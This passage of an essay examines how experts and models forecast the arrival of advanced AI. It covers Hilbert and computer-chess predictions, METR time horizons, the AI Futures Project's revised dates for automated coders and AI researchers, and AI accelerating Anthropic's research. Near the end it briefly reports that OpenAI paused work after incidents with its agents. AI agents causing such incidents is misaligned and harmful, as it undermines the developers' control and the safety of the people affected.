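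Even David Hilbert, one of the greatest mathematicians of his time, was bad at predicting when problems in his own field would be solved. MIRI recounts a lecture from the early 1920s in which he reportedly said that probably everyone present would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem. He said none would see a proof that a certain number involving the square root of 2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Mathematicians proved the transcendence result within a few years and Fermat's last theorem in 1994. If the new proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, it came last, and Hilbert had the order exactly backwards.

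Experts can struggle to predict when a milestone will be reached, even when progress is steady. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked participants when a program would beat the human world champion. One of the 43 gave the correct year, 1997. Thirteen gave years between 1992 and 1995, 28 gave years after 1997, and one said "never". Eleven people gave estimates that were at least 13 years too late. The participants knew computer chess very well, and the event was only eight years away.

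Defenders of expert forecasts can reasonably reply that forecasts of the next year or two are a fairer test. Over that period, some forecasters have been close on several AI tests and others far too pessimistic. Repeated surveys may make forecasters better at predicting the next year's progress. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its panel to run for three years, which gives participants some of the repetition and feedback they lack when forecasting human-level AI.

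Expertise in AI could also make researchers overconfident about later decades. Kahneman and Klein describe financial and intelligence professionals who get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements but little on their long-term ones, and who may become as confident in the second as in the first. The same could happen to an AI researcher who correctly predicted last year's test scores.

The other common defence of experts is that nobody else does better. The psychologist Philip Tetlock compared experts' political forecasts with other people's over many years. According to Kahneman and Klein, he found that experts were no better at long-term forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. A set of notes on his work, *Expert Political judgment*, adds that experts barely beat giving each of three outcomes a 33% chance, but beat undergraduates at Berkeley. Some knowledge evidently helps, even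 if a specialist gains little over an attentive reader. In AI, the specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament were less surprised by progress on tests than the superforecasters.

Doubts about experts are therefore a better reason to widen the range around whatever date one uses, as Armstrong and Sotala recommended, than to prefer a non-expert's date. In a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, simple formulas beat expert judgement in 63, did about equally well in 65 and did worse in 8. But those formulas were based on many similar cases with known outcomes, and there are no such cases for the arrival of human-level AI.

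### Refusing to give a date, and taking one back

Some experts have declined to give a date. Yoshua Bengio did so in earlier interviews, although by 2023 he was willing to give a range. Declining is honest if the expert has no idea, but people who must plan will then use an estimate from someone else, often someone more confident.

MIRI's 2013 post discussed a 2009 conversation in which Eliezer Yudkowsky expected AI to surpass people within one to ten decades, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable. MIRI answered that nobody should be 70% confident that AI will arrive within 30 years, or 70% confident that it will take more than 100. This rules out Aaronson's estimate if he was confident in it. But it allows one person to give a 60% chance of arrival by 2043 and another to give 5%, so it leaves most of the practical disagreement unresolved.

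Other experts have also given dates and then changed their minds. Around the start of 2026, Malcolm Murray, who co-wrote the *International AI Safety Report*, said many people had moved their dates later over the past year because they had realised how uneven AI's abilities were, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article. Others changed their minds in the opposite direction, as Gates did about AI in general and Karpathy did about coding agents. By November, the headline of Croxton's article included the words "I was seriously wrong".

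An expert's new date isn't reliable just because the expert admits the old one was wrong, though the admission is a good sign of honesty. Being surprised once gives an expert one piece of feedback, far less than a weather forecaster gets in a month. News coverage may also exaggerate how many experts have changed their minds, since an unchanged forecast is less newsworthy.

When forecasters publish probabilities, readers can check whether they overreact to news. If someone starts with a probability p and always updates it correctly, the squares of all her changes until the question is settled should add up, on average, to p(1 − p). For an initial 40% chance of human-level AI by 2030, that is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If she drops to 10% after a disappointing year and rises to 50% after an exciting one, the squares already add up to 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, with years still to go. One forecaster could reach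 this total by bad luck, but if most did, they would be overreacting. Gates and Karpathy gave no probabilities with their estimates, so nobody can check them this way.

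## Forecasts from trends and models, and why their dates move

Forecasters who extend a trend or build a model usually publish their assumptions, unlike Gates and Karpathy. Readers can then change one assumption at a time and see how the date shifts, often by years.

### From task length to a date

The AI Futures Project has called METR's time horizon, for all its flaws, the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. An AI model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR researchers introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed experts on software and research tasks lasting from one second to 16 hours. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, they then ran each model about eight times on every task and fitted a curve for its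 chance of success against the logarithm of the task's length. The horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%. For OpenAI's o3, a leading model of 2025, it was about 110 minutes of human working time, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

To get a date, a forecaster chooses the task length H₁ that the milestone requires. If the current horizon is H₀ and it doubles every d years, the wait is d × log₂(H₁/H₀).

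METR put Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in spring 2026. If the milestone requires a task that takes a person a full working year, or about 2,000 hours, that is 125 times 16 hours, or almost exactly seven doublings.

| Doubling time | Wait for seven doublings | Date reached from spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years | end of 2027 |
| 4 months | 2.3 years | summer 2028 |
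| 196 days | 3.7 years | end of 2029 |

The four-month figure is Kokotajlo's April estimate, and the 89-day and 196-day figures are January estimates by METR (2026). The 89-day figure covers only models released since 2024, while the 196-day figure goes back to 2019. A forecaster who uses 89 days assumes that the faster pace since 2024 will last, whereas one who uses 196 days treats it as partly a temporary burst. The same data series therefore gives waits that differ by a factor of two, even without considering uncertainty about what the tasks measure.

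The starting point is uncertain too. On its page of latest estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so forecasters are extending the trend from the limit of what METR can reliably measure. If the true horizon of Mythos Preview was 32 hours, every date in the table should be one doubling time earlier, or three to six and a half months.

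The choice of tasks matters more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and computer use, though with weaker data. Even within software the differences are large. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check. Its author had expected a factor of four. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, horizons are a half to a third as long as METR's. The horizon therefore differs by a factor of 40 to 60 between the easily checked tasks and ordinary company work, which is between five and six doublings, or nearly two years at four months each.

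The doubling time may also change. If the first doubling takes four months and the pace stays constant, seven doublings take 28 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the seven take 21 months, and if each takes 10% longer, they take 38. If the doublings keep getting 10% shorter, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. This may be roughly right, because someone who can manage a five-year project can probably manage a ten-year one, and a machine that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon.

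Nobody can yet tell from the data which way the trend will bend. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Project's model for depending too much on the direction of that bend. Changing the one parameter that controls it could move that model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model is easier to understand because it has eight parameters instead of 33, but its author still had to choose all eight.

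### The AI 2027 authors' revisions

The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts often enough for outsiders to see why the dates move. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* (2025) confirming that their medians had been later than the scenario's dates. The table shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts from the scenario's publication onward. The milestone they were forecasting changed twice, so only rows with the same milestone are comparable.

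| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | not given here | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

A superhuman coder is slightly stronger than the automated coder. The superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than either. It arrives when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI.

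The December 2025 dates were later mainly because the forecasters had changed their assumptions. In their new model, AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding. In April 2026 both the data and the assumptions changed. METR had revised its tasks and measured new AI models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and Kokotajlo responded by shortening his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

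The formula gives a rough idea of how much each change moved the date. The 80% horizon stood at about 1.5 hours that April. Three working years is 6,000 hours, or 12 doublings away, which take 66 months at the old pace. The faster doubling time cuts this to 48 months, and the lower requirement cuts another six. So about three quarters of the difference came from the doubling time, which was mostly a response to new data, and one quarter from the requirement, which was mostly a judgement. Lifland's dates support this, because his median moved by a similar amount even though he didn't cut his requirement.

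Even with both changes, a constant doubling time implies that an automated coder will arrive in late 2029. Kokotajlo's median was more than a year earlier because his model allows progress to speed up.

By August the team trusted time horizons less. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that they didn't know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumed that the gain, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2 at the time and 20 for an automated coder, so the gain must grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at his doubling time of five months, which gives May 2028.

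The required uplift matters much less with this method. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds only about three and a half months to the wait. But the present uplift matters a great deal. His evidence for it ranges from 1.04, which makes the wait 45 months, to 4, which makes it 13 months.

The team got similar dates from time horizons, from uplift and from AI companies' revenue, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same three people chose the inputs to all three methods, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

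The forecasts made in August were out of date in less than three months. On 5 November METR published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. It gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

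This revision came mostly from new data, which fit their model poorly. They calculated that the use of AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. So they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. In the median one, the superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027. If METR's figure is too high, however, they have discarded more than 95% of their simulations and kept the wrong ones. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date came out later.

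Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. One extends the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated, another extends employees' estimates of how much AI helps them, and others extend the recent pace of improvement in the company's models. All of these rely on evidence from one company, so if Anthropic has had an unusual year, they will all be wrong. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

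### Whether AI research speeds itself up

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate was about two, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

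Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, lists some of METR's own reasons for caution about these figures. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025. If the normal pace was 20% higher than the pace METR used for comparison, the acceleration is 1.6 times instead of 1.9.

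Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* that publishing what was driving the speed-up risked giving others "a road map" for going faster. That is a reasonable concern. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, though METR takes no payment for its work.

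Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks its result is more dramatic than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she infers from the doubled pace how much faster researchers must be working.

Cotra treats an AI system's capability as the product of training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms. Compute hasn't grown any faster, so algorithms must account for all of the acceleration. If they used to supply half the growth in capability, they must now be improving three times as fast for the overall growth rate to have doubled. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for doubt about how much of this speed-up is due to AI. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must have grown by the square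 of the speed-up, or between four and nine times. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, and she estimates that labour has grown about ten times in all.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate of ten, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Her estimate also depends on labour and experiments mattering equally. With equal weights, a 2.5-times speed-up in algorithms means labour must have grown 6.3 times, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. With a weight of 0.7 on labour, the required growth is 2.5^(1/0.7), or 3.7 times, and with a weight of 0.3 it is 21 times.

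Although some of his colleagues disagree, Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, has argued that writing much more code doesn't necessarily speed up research by the same factor. If half of a researcher's time goes to work other than coding, and AI doesn't help with that half, the research can't go more than twice as fast, even if AI writes the code instantly.

Later progress depends on whether the acceleration compounds. Suppose each improvement in AI makes research 1.5 times as fast. If the next improvement is 1.3 times as hard to find, it arrives in 87% of the time the previous one took, and progress keeps accelerating. If it is 1.7 times as hard, it takes 13% longer and the acceleration fades. Nobody has measured either number well enough to know which case is right, and the two lead to very different dates. If research stays twice as fast, ten years of work at the old rate takes five years.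 If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Mowshowitz, who had thought Karpathy's forecast too slow, thinks some people are now overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though without a slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He notes that past observations are noisy and that a small change in how fast things accelerate can move a date dramatically. He also asks why people needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves for months. Waiting for an outside check was sensible because the companies had reasons to exaggerate, but it means some of the November movement came from people starting to believe claims that were already months old.

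### Two opposite objections to models

Long before these revisions, Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected to the whole class of models that includes Cotra's. Her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy estimated the computing power needed to train transformative AI by comparing it with biology. The comparisons ranged from the computation a brain performs in one lifetime, about 10²⁴ operations, to the computation of all brains in evolutionary history, about 10⁴¹. She then projected when somebody could afford each amount. Her median estimate was around 2050.

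Yudkowsky argued in a 2021 reply, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, that brains and computers use computing power so differently that we can learn little about one from the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI must too. The computing power required falls as designers learn more. The calculation leaves out when they will learn enough, which nobody knows. Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power also left this out.

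Yudkowsky suspected that 2050 was too late, but his argument doesn't show it. Human-level AI may have to wait for a missing idea long after the hardware is ready, or a clever idea may make much weaker hardware sufficient. Etzioni had drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar premise. Yudkowsky's argument does show that available computing power alone doesn't determine the date.

Newer models partly avoid the problem by starting from what AI systems can do instead of what brains do. But it returns when forecasters choose the endpoint, because they have to decide that an 80% horizon of one year, or an uplift of 20, is enough to replace human engineers. There may also be some requirement that nobody has thought of.

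Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, thought that most forecasters' dates were far too early. In their 2023 paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and already be in wide use. They divided this into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

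| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running the AI costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
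| Wars don't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

Their target is much harder to reach than a superhuman AI researcher. They say explicitly that expensive superhuman AI, or cheap AI with uneven abilities, would not meet it. So their estimate doesn't directly contradict a forecast that AI will take over AI research in 2027.

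One obvious objection is that multiplying ten cautious probabilities will always give a small one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that their method is "almost fated to produce low odds". Their typical step has a probability of about 58%. If it were 80%, the product would be 11%, and if it were 90%, it would be 35%. Most people would struggle to say whether a vague step such as "researchers invent the algorithms" deserves 60% or 80%, but making that choice for all ten steps changes the result greatly.

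The probability given to each remaining step also has to rise as earlier steps succeed, because one success is evidence that the others are easier too. Suppose there is a 50% chance that human-level AI is easy and each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, and a 50% chance that it is hard and each step has a 30% chance. A forecaster who considers each step alone will give it 60%, and multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.6%. The true chance that all ten succeed is about 17%, nearly all of it from the easy case. After a single success, the chance of the next step rises from 60% to 75%.

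Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this trap and said they had avoided it. They assumed, for example, that a world on its way to transformative AI would build chip factories far faster than we do today. They also thought that success would make some steps harder, because governments would want to regulate AI and rivals might start a war. Both adjustments are sensible, but their 46% estimate for chips and power still seems low in a world where machine labour costs less than $25 an hour, since investors would have every reason to pay for the factories. The best reply is that factories and power stations take years to build, so there may not be enough time before 2043.

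The 16% for running costs is the lowest number in the table, and it rests on the kind of comparison Yudkowsky criticised. The forecasters estimated that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and gave an 80% chance that human-level AI would need an amount within a factor of 10,000 of that. So wide a range does little to narrow the answer. Yet raising this step to 80% lifts the total only to 2%, so a critic would have to dispute several steps to raise it much further.

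### Supplies and deliberate slowdowns

The step for chips and power also matters for short forecasts. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that making enough chips would be easy if the world needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion, which is too wide a range to turn into a date. In its grading of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project said it expected growth in both training compute and human research staff to slow. If compute growth has supplied half of all progress and then halves, the overall pace falls by a quarter, and work that would have taken ten years at the old pace takes more than thirteen.

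AI revenue can't keep growing at its recent rate for long either. Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had passed $10 billion by early 2026. Four more years at that rate would bring it to $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy. Growth must therefore slow before 2030, and the AI Futures Project assumed a rate of five to seven times a year. Slower revenue growth would make it harder to pay for larger data centres, which could slow AI progress unless AI was by then improving fast enough without them.

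Shortages look less important for the next year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found no evidence of significant bottlenecks. METR expressed low confidence in this finding because its view of possible bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data changed several times during the assessment. Halstead has suggested a different limit, which is that faster coding may stop helping developers much if they can't trust what AI systems produce.

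Developers and governments can also choose to slow down, and past trends cannot show whether they will. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In September it again paused work on its most capable models after further incidents with its agents, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call that month for the whole industry to slow down, but Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, did not. METR was inside Anthropic at the time and found that the company's progress was accelerating.

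A two-week pause at one company barely affects a forecast measured in years, but a long international pause would change it completely. The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave out this possibility, so readers have to account for it themselves. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if development continues at full speed. If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that would reduce this to 10%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 45%. The milestone is then more likely not to arrive in 2027, even though nobody has changed their view of the technology.

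Forecasts can influence this choice. Lifland and colleagues used the same post to call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments and companies act on the warning, the superhuman AI researcher will not arrive in 2027, and people may remember the forecast as another false alarm. A forecast can also help make itself true if it leads investors to spend more or governments to race. Sarma and colleagues list this influence on events among the limitations of current forecasting methods.

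Such forecasts are also harder to check because they apply only if nobody deliberately slows development. If someone does, nobody will know what would have happened at full speed. Critics and defenders could also argue about whether a partial slowdown was large enough to count.
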